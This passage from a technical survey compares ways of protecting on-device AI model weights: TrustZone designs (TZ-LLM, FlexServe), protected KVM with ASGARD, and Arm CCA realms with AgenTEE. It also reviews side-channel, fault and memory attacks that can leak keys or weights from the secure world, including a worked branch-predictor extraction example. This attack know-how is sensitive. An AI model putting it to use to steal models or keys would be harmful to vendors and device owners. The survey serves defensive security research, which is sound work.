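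Their other objection was that the tables do not control devices that read memory by themselves. In principle, FlexServe's hypervisor solves this by also supervising the IOMMU. The hypervisor stops Linux from changing the IOMMU's page tables directly and removes hidden pages from them for every device except the NPU.

*FlexServe* argues that this supervision barely slows the normal world, because Linux rarely changes the registers that hold the location of the IOMMU's tables. However, its tests on other apps used an in-memory database and a set of processor benchmarks, neither of which uses devices much. A test with heavy network or storage traffic would be more convincing.

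FlexServe's gain also depends on how much of the memory clearing can overlap with other work. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, clearing 8 gigabytes took about as long as reading the model from storage, so most of the clearing could happen during the reading. Clearing was twice as fast with four processor cores. On FlexServe's board, clearing took 6.44 seconds and reading took 3.27, so clearing added at least 3 seconds of delay unless the computation was long enough to overlap with the remainder.

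Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two systems. FlexServe's contiguous-memory version resembles TZ-LLM, but the FlexServe team wrote it, and the main test did not let it keep early layers in memory. The 1.85 figure may therefore overstate FlexServe's advantage over TZ-LLM. Even so, scattered pages are easier to obtain than a contiguous block when a phone has little free memory.

### What each design adds to the trusted computing base

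TZ-LLM adds less code at the most privileged levels, while FlexServe has a smaller program for running the model.

| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main protection for the weights | Address space controller | Stage-2 page tables and the IOMMU |
| New privileged code | 112 lines in the trusted operating system | About 4,500 lines in the hypervisor and secure monitor |
| Code for the NPU | About 1,000 lines, at the level of a trusted application | Linux's driver, isolated during protected jobs |
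| Program that runs the model | llama.cpp, with about 1,200 lines added to overlap loading and computation | About 3,300 lines |

A flaw in FlexServe's hypervisor could expose every hidden page, and a flaw in its secure monitor code could expose the whole device. Wang and colleagues run their small driver with few privileges, so an attacker who took it over could control the NPU but not read other trusted applications' memory. However, TZ-LLM's trusted application contains the encryption library OpenSSL and llama.cpp, a large, general-purpose program for running language models. A flaw in llama.cpp could reveal the weights.

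*FlexServe* also assumes that everything in the secure world is trustworthy. TZ-LLM's design allows for hostile trusted applications, as long as the trusted operating system isolates them from one another. The difference matters on phones that already have dozens of trusted applications from different companies.

### What it would take to use them on phones

Both teams used boards with Rockchip's RK3588, a chip with an openly available NPU driver. Rockchip's software for running models on the NPU is closed-source, so FlexServe relied on a community project that had worked out how the NPU operates. Wang and colleagues examined the open Linux driver for Qualcomm's NPUs and concluded that they could extract a similarly small driver from it, but they did not build one.

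Only a manufacturer could install either system. TZ-LLM requires changes to the trusted operating system and to Linux. FlexServe needs new code in the secure monitor and control of the hypervisor privilege level, where some phones already run another hypervisor.

The model also takes up as much memory as before while running. The OnePlus 12 had about 7 gigabytes free after start-up, less than Llama-3-8B needs at 8 bits per weight. When FlexServe ran a model of that size with 10 of the board's 16 gigabytes already in use, Linux began moving other data to storage and the first token took longer to arrive. Models with 1 to 4 billion weights, which take roughly 1 to 4 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, would fit more easily on a phone.

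## Do protected virtual machines work better than TrustZone?

A vendor can also run its model in a protected virtual machine, which the phone's main operating system starts and schedules but cannot read. The virtual machine can take ordinary memory as needed and run the accelerator's existing Linux software. One version, protected KVM, works on current chips but still relies on the secure world. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture does not rely on the secure world but needs newer processors.

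### How protected KVM hides memory from Android

A virtual machine has its own operating system and runs under a hypervisor. Linux includes a hypervisor called KVM, which normally lets the host (the Linux system running the virtual machines) read all of their memory. Protected KVM, or pKVM, prevents this by splitting the hypervisor in two. A small part runs at EL2, a more privileged level than the Linux kernel's, and controls access to memory. The larger part stays in the kernel and does jobs such as scheduling, which don't require reading a virtual machine's data. The small part has about 12,000 lines of code, according to Moon and colleagues, who built ASGARD on pKVM. Android offers protected virtual machines through the Android Virtualization Framework.

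Every page of memory has one owner: the host, a virtual machine or the small hypervisor. An owner can give a page away or lend it. When Linux gives pages to a protected machine, the hypervisor removes them from the stage-2 page tables that Linux uses. The machine can later lend a page back as a shared buffer, so that an app can pass the machine a photo. Linux can reclaim a machine's pages at any time, but the hypervisor erases them first.

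The phone therefore doesn't have to set memory aside when it starts, and the pages can be anywhere in RAM. But the protection depends on software. The processor enforces the page tables, but the hypervisor controls their contents, so a flaw in the hypervisor could expose every protected virtual machine. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, raises this as a limitation of Android's framework.

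### How ASGARD gives a virtual machine the NPU

Standard pKVM leaves every device with the host, so a protected model has to run on the processor cores. ASGARD adds a way to hand over the NPU. Moon and colleagues built it for Android 13 on Rockchip's RK3588S, a variant of the chip used to test TZ-LLM and FlexServe. It works as follows:

1. Secure boot checks the hypervisor. Before Linux can interfere, the hypervisor takes control of the IOMMU and of the switch that resets the NPU.
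2. Linux loads the virtual machine. The machine starts only if the vendor signed its software, the platform is genuine and the phone is still in its manufacturer-locked state.
3. The machine proves its identity to the vendor's server and receives the model over an encrypted connection. It keeps an encrypted copy in ordinary storage for later use.
4. The machine requests the NPU. If no other machine is using it, the hypervisor gives the machine access to the NPU's registers and gives the NPU access to the machine's memory.
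5. An app sends an input through shared memory, and the machine returns the answer without confidence scores.

Whenever control of the NPU transfers, the hypervisor resets it to erase anything the previous job left in its registers. The researchers also turned off the NPU's optional internal memory, where weights might otherwise have remained. The requests to acquire and release the NPU each took less than 0.04 milliseconds.

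ASGARD's protected virtual machine runs Linux, so it can use Rockchip's closed-source NPU software without changes. Unlike StrongBox and FlexServe, ASGARD doesn't change the secure monitor.

ASGARD might be harder to support on other phones. On Google's Pixel 6, software outside the secure world can reset the accelerator only through Trusty, the phone's trusted operating system. ASGARD's hypervisor would need extra code to request resets, and each reset would take longer. Sharing the NPU also needs more testing, because Moon and colleagues report no experiment in which ordinary apps compete with a protected model for it, though TZ-LLM's developers did test this.

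### The cost of leaving the virtual machine

When an NPU reaches a neural-network operation it doesn't support, it sends an interrupt so that the processor can take over. Linux receives the interrupt first, so the processor has to leave the protected virtual machine, let Linux forward the interrupt and then return. It has to leave again to acknowledge the interrupt. Delivering an interrupt this way took 3.7 times as long as delivering it to an unprotected driver.

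ASGARD reduces these exits by reordering the computation. Suppose a network has two branches, each with NPU work followed by a processor step. Software that completes one branch before starting the other interrupts the NPU twice. ASGARD does the NPU work for both branches, then both processor steps, so it interrupts the NPU only once. This helps only if the model has branches that don't depend on each other.

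The table shows the number of exits and the added delay compared with an unprotected model. SSD models detect objects in images, and Lite Transformer processes text.

| Model | Exits, default order | Exits, new order | Added delay, default order | Added delay, new order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1 | 1.39% | No change in order |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 10 | 2.62% | No change in order |
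| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

SSD-MobileNetV1 ran slightly faster with protection than without it, but protection itself doesn't speed up a model. The unprotected version apparently kept the default order, and would probably have run faster with the new order too.

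Moon and colleagues also timed MobileNetV1 with the NPU handover included. ASGARD took 2.01 percent longer than the unprotected model and was 4.3 times as fast as a simulated version of ShadowNet, which disguises weights and computes with them outside the TEE. These times exclude the delay in passing inputs and results between the app and the protected virtual machine.

The results are good for small models, but Moon and colleagues did not test a large language model. They gave each virtual machine 512 megabytes of memory, and the Lite Transformer tests used only 16 tokens. An 8-gigabyte model would add the work of obtaining memory and loading weights, which took much of the effort in TZ-LLM and FlexServe.

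### What ASGARD asks a vendor to trust

The virtual machine contains a Linux kernel, the NPU software and the program that runs the model. To make it smaller, Moon and colleagues turned off 471 of the kernel's 915 options and removed the usual command-line tools. This shrank the machine's image from 28.0 to 17.4 megabytes, including 5.6 megabytes for the software that runs models on the NPU. The image is still much larger than the trusted operating systems on two older phones, the Pixel XL (1.5 megabytes) and the Galaxy S7 (0.21 megabytes).

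A flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel could expose the vendor's model. But the virtual machine cannot read the rest of the phone's memory, so an attacker would need another flaw to reach it. Running the same code in TrustZone's secure world would put more at risk, because the secure world has access to normal memory.

ASGARD adds about 2,200 lines to the hypervisor, mostly to control the IOMMU. Managing the IOMMU's power and clock in the hypervisor would have added another 13,000, so ASGARD leaves those jobs to Linux. On this chip, Linux cannot exploit that control to bypass the IOMMU, because the NPU and its IOMMU share a power supply, and turning off the IOMMU also turns off the NPU. A chip with separate power supplies would need a different solution.

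Linux also still controls interrupts, so an attacker could send a false one to make the virtual machine use the NPU's results before they are ready. In principle, an attacker who chose the intermediate values could make later layers pass their weights through to the output. Moon and colleagues think extracting a model this way would be difficult, because the model has many layers, some of which discard information. The hypervisor could prevent the attack by checking that each interrupt is genuine, but their prototype doesn't do this.

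The vendor must still trust TrustZone's secure world, whose privileged software can read the protected virtual machine. Moving a model out of TrustZone keeps the model's code away from fingerprints and payment keys, but it does not protect the model from flaws in TrustZone.

### How realms work

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) extends the Armv9-A processor design with a realm world for protected virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, and a root world for the secure monitor. The hardware allows or blocks each memory access by comparing the processor's current world with the world that the memory belongs to.

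| Software running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The secure world cannot read a realm, so an attacker who takes over a payment application, or even the whole trusted operating system, cannot read a model in the realm world. A flaw in the model's software also cannot expose the keys in secure memory. The secure monitor can still read everything, so the vendor must still trust it.

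An ordinary hypervisor still manages memory and processor time, but firmware called the Realm Management Monitor checks any operation that affects a realm. Abdollahi and colleagues compare the monitor's roughly 27,000 lines of code with about 300,000 for the hypervisor, which no longer belongs to the trusted computing base. pKVM's trusted part is smaller still, but CCA's main gain is the hardware barrier between the secure and realm worlds.

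Like protected KVM, CCA can assign memory in pages while the device is running.

Abdollahi and colleagues (2025) describe how a vendor could deliver a model to a realm. The phone first loads a public software image that contains no secrets. Once the realm is active, the hypervisor can no longer put anything into its memory. The Realm Management Monitor then produces an attestation report covering the realm's initial contents and the phone's firmware. The vendor checks the report and sends the model over an encrypted connection.

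The public image comes from a third party that both the vendor and the user trust, since the user also has an interest in what the software does. The image can include limits set by the vendor, such as an expiry date or a maximum number of uses. When the model reaches a limit, the realm shuts down and releases its memory.

### What the first on-device study measured

The 2025 study ran eight models, from a 9-megabyte image classifier to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, on Arm's Fixed Virtual Platform, software that simulates a CCA processor. TinyLlama took up 1.2 gigabytes and ran in a 2-gigabyte realm, far more than TrustZone usually allows. But the realm also has to hold an operating system and software libraries. A 261-megabyte speech model had a 3.65-gigabyte realm, which would take up much of the memory on most phones.

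Running a model in a realm took 17 to 22 percent more processor instructions than running it in an ordinary virtual machine. Reading inputs and writing results had much higher overheads, up to 133 percent, but these steps were a tiny part of the total. Most of the extra work came from handling interrupts and similar events. Even a routine timer causes an exit from the realm, which the Realm Management Monitor has to handle before the hypervisor can.

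Running 20 percent more instructions may not take 20 percent longer. The simulator executes the right instructions but does not accurately model caches or memory delays, so Abdollahi and colleagues treat their figures as preliminary.

The researchers also tested membership inference. Putting the model in a realm reduced the attack's success by an average of 8.3 percentage points across two image classifiers, three datasets and three amounts of attacker data. The average hides large differences:

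| Test | Attacker has the weights | Attacker sees only labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet on CIFAR-100, with less attacker data | 83.9% | 50.0% |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, with the most attacker data | 91.9% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with the least attacker data | 57.3% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the attack did better without the weights. An attacker with the weights can also obtain the labels, so having the weights should not weaken the attack. The white-box attack probably learned poorly from so little data.

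The ResNet18 results matter more to a vendor with sensitive training data. Across the nine ResNet18 tests, the attack succeeded 69 to 86 percent of the time even with the model in a realm. An attacker may still be able to tell from the model's answers who was in the training data, although a realm can hide the weights.

### Separate realms for an AI agent

An AI agent uses a language model to plan tasks and carry them out with other software. On a phone, the model, the agent and the apps it uses may come from different companies, each with its own secrets to protect, such as the model's weights, the agent's code and instructions, or a banking app's credentials.

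AgenTEE puts each of these components in its own realm. The realms check one another's attestation reports, then communicate through shared memory that Linux cannot read. The model's realm also protects its KV cache, which can reveal earlier parts of the conversation and the agent's secret instructions. The user's requests still pass through Android, so the design assumes that users trust their own phones.

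Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues tested AgenTEE with OpenCCA, a prototype of the architecture that runs on an inexpensive Radxa Rock 5B board. They built a chatbot and a trip planner and ran each with two language models. The tests used one realm for the agent and one for the model, but none for third-party apps. The table compares AgenTEE's median time per request, in seconds, with that of two less protected setups.

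| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | Ordinary virtual machines | Realms | Realms compared with processes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, GPT2-Medium | 93.5 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 5.1% longer |
| Trip planner, GPT2-Medium | 163.8 | 169.0 | 170.8 | 4.2% longer |
| Chatbot, Llama-3.2-1B | 277.8 | 284.9 | 289.6 | 4.2% longer |
| Trip planner, Llama-3.2-1B | 462.3 | 473.3 | 485.2 | 4.9% longer |

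The paper lists 4.08 percent for the last row, but the times it reports work out to 4.9 percent. The headline claim of less than 5.15 percent overhead therefore holds for complete requests. For the model's computation alone, the overhead reached 6.57 percent. In three of the four tests, using ordinary virtual machines added more time than turning them into realms did.

The waits are a bigger problem. The chatbot took nearly five minutes to answer with a model of about 1 billion weights, because the board is slow and the model ran only on its CPU. A faster phone or an accelerator would help. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues expect a planned extension of CCA to let realms use GPUs and NPUs securely.

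AgenTEE's realms took at most 2.5 percent longer per request than ordinary virtual machines. The 2025 study used a different platform and measured instruction counts instead of time, finding 17 to 22 percent more instructions than with ordinary virtual machines. The Radxa board's processor uses an older Arm design without CCA's hardware memory check, so OpenCCA can be used to estimate speed roughly but not to test the protection.

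### What hardware exists in late 2026

AgenTEE reported in April 2026 that no hardware with CCA was commercially available. That has since changed for servers. Microsoft states that its Cobalt 200 server processor implements CCA and encrypts memory by default. According to Kishan (2026) in *Ignite 2026*, customers could rent virtual machines on Cobalt 200 in 14 regions by November 20, 2026, and Microsoft planned to reach 23 by the end of the year. Fujitsu has also designed a server processor that uses CCA, called MONAKA, according to Arm's *Servers and Cloud Computing blog*.

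Renting a virtual machine on such a processor does not necessarily provide a realm. In mid-2026, Microsoft's guide to confidential virtual machines described AMD and Intel technologies but none from Arm. The guide predates the general release of Cobalt 200, so Microsoft may have added an Arm option since.

The evidence for CCA on phones consists of plans and prototypes. Arm lists personal devices among its intended uses, but neither on-device study used a phone. An Armv9-A processor can create realms only if it has the Realm Management Extension, so a vendor would have to check that the particular chip has it and that the phone's firmware supports realms.

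Android's AISeal already runs AI workloads in protected virtual machines to protect the user's data. Similar isolation could hide a vendor's weights from the phone's owner, but the vendor would need to verify the virtual machine's software before sending them.

### How the options compare with TrustZone

| | TrustZone | Protected KVM | CCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | Usually a small block reserved at start-up | Ordinary pages, assigned as needed | Ordinary pages, assigned as needed |
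| Accelerator | Usually outside; research designs can borrow it | ASGARD can assign the NPU to a machine | Not used in either on-device study; secure assignment is planned |
| Vendor's software | A trusted application for a specialised operating system | A virtual machine that can run Linux | A virtual machine that can run Linux |
| Privileged code to trust | Secure monitor and trusted operating system | The same, plus a small hypervisor | Secure monitor and Realm Management Monitor |
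| Reading the memory chips | Encryption not required | No added protection | Encrypted realm memory |

The clearest advantage of protected virtual machines over TrustZone is in developing and releasing software. A vendor can develop a model with familiar Linux tools instead of adapting it to each phone's trusted operating system. In ASGARD, the vendor signs its own machine image, whereas a trusted application normally needs approval from whoever controls the phone's signing keys. The phone maker still decides whether apps can start protected machines, and would have to install ASGARD's changes to the hypervisor.

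Whether protected virtual machines have an advantage in memory depends on which TrustZone design a vendor could use. TZ-LLM and FlexServe already give the secure world gigabytes of memory while the phone is running, and have run much larger language models than ASGARD or AgenTEE. Protected virtual machines offer flexible memory as a standard feature, but the model takes up just as much of the phone's RAM as it would under TrustZone.

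CCA offers the most protection against an owner who tampers with the phone. Moon and colleagues expect its memory encryption to stop attackers from reading a model directly from the memory chips. But both on-device studies exclude physical attacks and assume the processor works as designed, so they provide no evidence of protection against an owner who attacks the processor.

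## What can leak from a secure world that is working as designed?

An attacker who can't read a trusted application's memory can sometimes still work out what it is doing by measuring side channels, such as its running time, power use and use of shared parts of the chip. A neural network's structure leaks this way fairly easily, but its exact weights are much harder to recover. The key that decrypts the model is often a better target, since it is only a few bytes long and can be used to recover every weight exactly.

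### Why the designs leave side channels out

*FlexServe*, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* and the AgenTEE paper by Abdollahi and colleagues all exclude side channels, and none gives a reason in its threat model. Wang and colleagues also exclude them for TZ-LLM, on the grounds that side channels are "orthogonal" to their concern and that complementary techniques can defend against them. They exclude physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not require memory encryption, which they expect future hardware to provide.

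The first reason is fair for a research prototype, since finding memory for a language model is a separate problem from hiding its timing. But TZ-LLM's speed measurements don't include the slowdown from any such defence, so they don't show how fast a defended system would be. The second reason doesn't help vendors whose phones are already sold, because an update can't add memory encryption to a chip that lacks it.

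Intel also excluded side channels when it defined what SGX, its TEE, protects against. Researchers then repeatedly used them to break SGX's protection, according to *Hardware-Backed Heist* (Ryan, 2019), a study of TrustZone on Qualcomm chips.

TZ-LLM also exposes some information to Linux, which supplies the memory, reads the encrypted file and schedules the NPU. An attacker who controls Linux can count and time the requests for this work without any special measurements. This leak matters little for Llama-3-8B, whose structure is public, but could matter to a company that designed its own network.

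### How one world can observe the other's cache use

TrustZone's cache labels stop the normal world from reading secure data, but either world's data can still push the other's out of the cache. A cache is divided into sets, each of which holds only a few blocks of memory, typically 64 bytes per block. In a Prime+Probe attack, the attacker fills a set with its own data, lets the trusted application run, and then times how long the data takes to read back. A slow read suggests that the application used memory belonging to the same set and pushed the attacker's data out. The attacker learns roughly which addresses the application used, but not what they contained.

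*TruSpy* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) recovered a complete AES encryption key from the secure world this way. One version of the attack needed control of the operating system, while another ran as an Android app with no special permissions. Both targeted an old AES program that looks up values in tables at positions that depend on the key. Newer Arm processors have AES instructions that avoid these tables.

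*ARMageddon* (2015) tested cache leaks from the secure world on commercial phones. On an Alcatel phone, the researchers could tell whether a trusted application was using a valid or an invalid signing key. A Samsung Galaxy S6 emptied its cache whenever it switched between the normal and secure worlds, but the attack still worked because the researchers took repeated measurements while the trusted application was running. They did not have the application's source code and tried only simple attacks.

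Ryan's attack was more precise because he controlled the operating system and could measure the cache after very short slices of the trusted application's work. He recovered a full 256-bit signing key from Qualcomm's version of Android's protected key store within hours. Qualcomm had a fix by October 2018.

None of these attacks targeted a neural network, but a model vendor relies on the same kinds of keys. If the AES key for a model file leaked, the attacker could decrypt the whole file. If the key that signs attestation reports leaked, the attacker could impersonate a genuine TEE and request the model from the vendor's server. In either case, the attacker would have an exact copy of the model without observing the neural network.

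Later work shows that the leaks depend on the chip and its firmware. *Prime+Reset*, by Chen, Pashrashid and colleagues, tests which parts of a HiKey 960 board the two worlds share. The board cleared each core's own first-level cache on a world switch, but cores in the same group still shared a larger second-level cache. The paper also reports a new leak in the prefetcher, which loads data that a program seems likely to need next. This leak carried 776 kibibits per second between the worlds, with an error rate below 2 percent. It requires a program in the secure world written to send the data, so it does not let an attacker steal a model from an ordinary trusted application.

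### What the access pattern of a neural network gives away

An ordinary layer reads all its weights in the same order regardless of the input or the weights' values, so the memory addresses it reads depend on the layer's size and type. An attacker who sees a program read through 4 megabytes of memory once might guess that it has just run a layer with about 4 million 8-bit weights. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists layer types and network depth among the details that cache and memory access patterns can reveal.

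Researchers have recovered network structure in several ways:

- *Memory addresses.* *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) reconstructs a network's layers from the addresses sent to the memory chips and the traffic between the processor and a graphics card.
- *Electromagnetic signals.* Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, trained a classifier to recognise common image networks from the signals that a Jetson Nano's graphics processor gives off.
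- *Power use.* *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes work by Xiang and colleagues, who identified well-known networks running on a Raspberry Pi.

These experiments did not run the networks inside TrustZone, but the same signals would probably leak from the secure world, since TrustZone does not change how a processor draws power or addresses memory.

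Knowing a model's structure helps an attacker, but they still have to find the weights to get a working copy. In the 2019 study, knowing the structure improved the success rate of adversarial examples by 50.4 percent. An attacker can also use it to choose what kind of surrogate model to train. Attackers who already know which public model a company fine-tuned gain little from learning the structure, because the public version has the same one.

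### Recovering weights from yes-or-no steps

Weights can leak when a program's next step depends on a computed value. A common example is ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. A simple program checks whether each number is positive and then takes one of two paths, called branches. The processor's branch predictor uses past behaviour to guess which branch the program will take next. If both worlds share the predictor, an attacker in the normal world can work out which branch the trusted application took.

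*TrustZoneTunnel* (Xu, Ding and Fei, 2024) used this leak to copy small neural networks that ran in OP-TEE on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. The attacker controls Linux, can interrupt the trusted application every few instructions and knows the program's code. For each neuron (a unit that produces one of a layer's outputs), the attacker adjusts the input until the neuron's value is almost exactly zero, where the ReLU branch changes direction.

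Each such input gives one equation. Suppose a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + 1, and its value is zero for the inputs (1, 3) and (2, 5). Then:

w₁ + 3w₂ + 1 = 0
2w₁ + 5w₂ + 1 = 0

The only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. In practice, the attacker learns a neuron's weights only up to a common scale, which is enough to build a network that gives the same answers. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can choose inputs that set the values entering the second, then repeat this for each later layer. The attack does not need the model's outputs.

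The table shows five of the seven networks that Xu and colleagues tested. The reported attack times appear to be for a single query, so the last column multiplies them by the number of queries.

| Network | Weights and biases | Queries | Time per query under attack | Implied total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-layer, 10 inputs | 210 | 8,192 | 0.24 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Four-layer, 80 inputs | 4,020 | 131,072 | 1.7 seconds | 2.6 days |
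| Three-layer, 784 inputs | 25,120 | 524,288 | 3.9 seconds | 24 days |
| LeNet-5 | 44,426 | 1,048,576 | 11.6 seconds | 141 days |
| Larger three-layer, 784 inputs | 100,480 | 2,097,152 | 13.6 seconds | 330 days |

This is direct evidence that weights can leak from TrustZone without a flaw in the trusted software. But the networks are tiny, and an attacker who could send a million queries to LeNet-5 could also train a good surrogate from its outputs alone. The attack is more useful when the app hides the model's outputs.

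Larger models would be harder to copy this way for reasons besides time. Optimised code often computes ReLU with an instruction that picks the larger of two numbers, so there is no branch to observe. Many language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, and running the model on an NPU would bypass the processor's branch predictor.

Xu and colleagues say that newer Arm cores, such as the Cortex-A76 in a Xiaomi phone, predict branches differently and would need an adapted attack. Chen and colleagues found no sharing of the branch predictor between worlds on their HiKey 960. That board includes the same core design as the Raspberry Pi 3B+, so the disagreement may come from the firmware or from how the two teams ran their tests.

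### Reading the memory chips

An attacker with physical access to a device's memory could copy the model's weights. TZ-LLM and FlexServe decrypt models into main memory, which may be unencrypted. An 8-gigabyte model is far too large for the processor's caches, so nearly all its weights travel from the memory chips to the processor for each token. Someone who could record this traffic would get an exact copy of the model without any queries or training.

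The main difficulty is connecting to the wires between the processor and the memory. Many phones stack the memory on top of the processor in one package, so these wires are hard to reach. Development boards and cameras with separate memory chips are easier targets.

Encrypting memory would hide the weights, but not necessarily the order in which the processor reads them. The 2019 address-tracing attack used only memory addresses and traffic patterns, so it could still work if the contents were encrypted.

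### Measuring power and electromagnetic signals

A processor's power use varies slightly with the numbers it handles. To recover a secret weight, an attacker records the power use during many runs with known inputs. For each possible value of the weight, the attacker predicts how the power should vary between inputs, then chooses the value whose predictions best fit the recordings. The attacker can do the same kind of attack with electromagnetic signals, without cutting into the power supply.

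Side-channel attacks have recovered details of models running on microcontrollers. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered the number of layers, the activation functions and the weights of a small network on a Cortex-M3, a chip without TrustZone. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) used leakage from the ReLU activation function on a Cortex-M7 to help extract several kinds of network. Microcontrollers are relatively easy targets because they do few calculations at once. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026), an attack on parallel hardware recovered filters with one input channel but had difficulty with two.

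Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, asked whether such attacks could recover a complete, trained network. They simulated an attacker with unrealistically good measurements, free of any noise. The table shows how many recorded runs this attacker needed to recover an AES key or to make an approximate copy of a network that was as accurate as the original.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Recorded runs needed |
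| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES key | Not applicable | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The number of runs depends much more on a network's depth than on its total number of weights. Activations vary less in deeper layers, which gives the attacker less information for telling possible weights apart. Rounding also hides small differences. In the 16-bit format the researchers used, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125, so if one possible weight would add 0.001 to 8 and another would add 0.003, both results round to 8 and the attacker can't distinguish the weights at that step.

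Rounding makes exact recovery difficult but makes approximate copies work better, because many small errors disappear later in the network. Exact recovery could take more than 150,000 runs even for simple networks, compared with 5,000 for a working copy of the eight-layer classifier. A thief who recovered only the first few layers still needed less data to train the rest and could make more effective adversarial examples.

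Noise reduces the number of weights an attacker can recover. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level from an earlier electromagnetic attack on a graphics processor and simulated 12.24 million runs of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier. They recovered exactly 33.9 percent of the first layer's 864 weights but only 1.7 percent of the second layer's. A device owner who ran the model ten times a second could collect that many recordings in about two weeks, so the main obstacle is the quality of the measurements.

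These results suggest that current power attacks are unlikely to be able to copy a language model from a phone. They are less reassuring for small devices, whose models often use integers, because Qaiss and colleagues tested only floating-point models and say that integer models may be easier to attack.

### Causing errors through power controls and memory

An attacker can interfere with a computation as well as observe it. Operating systems adjust a processor's speed and voltage to save power. If the clock runs too fast for the voltage, some circuits do not finish in time and produce wrong results. CLKSCREW, a 2017 attack, used these controls from a compromised operating system to cause errors in the secure world. Ryan reports that CLKSCREW extracted a key from a deliberately weak AES program and bypassed code signing on a Nexus 6 phone. VoltJockey, which Qiu and colleagues published in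 2019, attacked TrustZone by manipulating the voltage.

Errors in a model's calculations would mostly produce wrong answers, which are of little use to a thief. Errors in a cryptographic calculation or a signature check are more dangerous. A faulty signature check, for example, could let an attacker load an unauthorised trusted application and then perhaps use a software flaw to reach the model. Both TZ-LLM and ASGARD leave some control of the NPU's power or clock to Linux, so a vendor using either design should test whether this could cause exploitable errors.

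An attack called Rowhammer causes similar failures in memory. A program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes work by Carru that used such changes to reach secure memory and extract RSA keys. According to the paper, Rowhammer is easier to prevent than other attacks on TrustZone.

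On microcontrollers, the worlds also share the bus that connects the processor to memory and peripherals. BUSted, an attack that Rodrigues, Oliveira and Pinto presented in 2024, measures the small delays when secure code and a peripheral compete for the bus. Turning off interrupts during inference, as VECODI does, might not prevent this, because a peripheral that the attacker set up beforehand can keep using the bus while the processor is busy. From these delays, an attacker could more easily learn when a model reads memory than what its weights are.

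### What the defences cost

The most direct defence against cache and branch attacks is to write programs whose memory accesses and branches never depend on secret values. Most of a neural network's arithmetic already has this property, so the overhead should be small. The encryption code needs the most care, and AES instructions help by removing its table lookups. But such programs are hard to get right. *BLACKOUT* (2025) points out that a compiler can add leaks absent from the source code, and that processor optimisations can add more.

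This approach does not hide a network's size. To hide it, a trusted application would have to run extra layers or read extra memory so that different models looked alike. Few vendors are likely to try this, because making a 1-gigabyte model look like an 8-gigabyte one would lose most of the advantage of a small model.

Clearing the caches at every world switch stops an attacker from examining what the trusted application left behind, but each world then has to reload its data. It does not stop an attacker who takes measurements while the application is running, as tests on the Galaxy S6 showed. Giving each world its own part of the cache addresses that problem but leaves each with less cache. *ARMageddon* notes that this slows programs and that a cache can be divided into only a limited number of parts. Deng, Matyunin and colleagues (2021) tested two secure cache designs in *Evaluation of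 Cache Attacks on Arm Processors and Secure Caches* and found that such designs can have their own weaknesses.

For the branch predictor, Xu and colleagues propose adding eight dummy branches with random directions whenever the processor enters the secure world. This prevents the attacker from lining up its own branches with those of the trusted application. They call the change lightweight but do not report its effect on speed. A trusted application could also watch for unusually frequent interruptions, since LeNet-5 took 44 times as long to run under their attack.

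Limiting the number of queries would slow several attacks. At 1,000 queries a day, making the 1,048,576 queries that Xu and colleagues needed for LeNet-5 would take almost three years on one phone, although a thief could divide the work among many phones. The query count would also need replay-protected storage. Such a limit might suit an app that checks a user's face a few times a day, but not one that labels every photo in a large collection.

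## How often is the secure world itself broken into?

A flaw in the secure world's software can let an attacker read the model's weights without measuring timing or power. Researchers have found serious flaws in all the widely used TrustZone systems they have studied, and in December 2025 a team presented an attack that took over the entire secure world of a Xiaomi phone. These studies count flaws, or phones that still accept flawed software, so they don't show how often thieves break into the secure world. The counts also depend partly on how hard people have looked.

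### The record from 2013 to 2018

*Understanding the Prevailing Security Vulnerabilities in TrustZone-assisted TEE Systems* (Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic study of these flaws. It covered 207 reports from 2013 to mid-2018, mostly about TrustZone software from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro, which maintained OP-TEE. Of these, 124 were listed in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. The researchers rated 65 percent of those 124 as critical (53) or severe (27).

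Over the same period the catalogue gained 1,647 entries for Linux, a far larger program, and 30 percent of them were critical or severe. TrustZone software had fewer known flaws, but a larger share of them were that serious.

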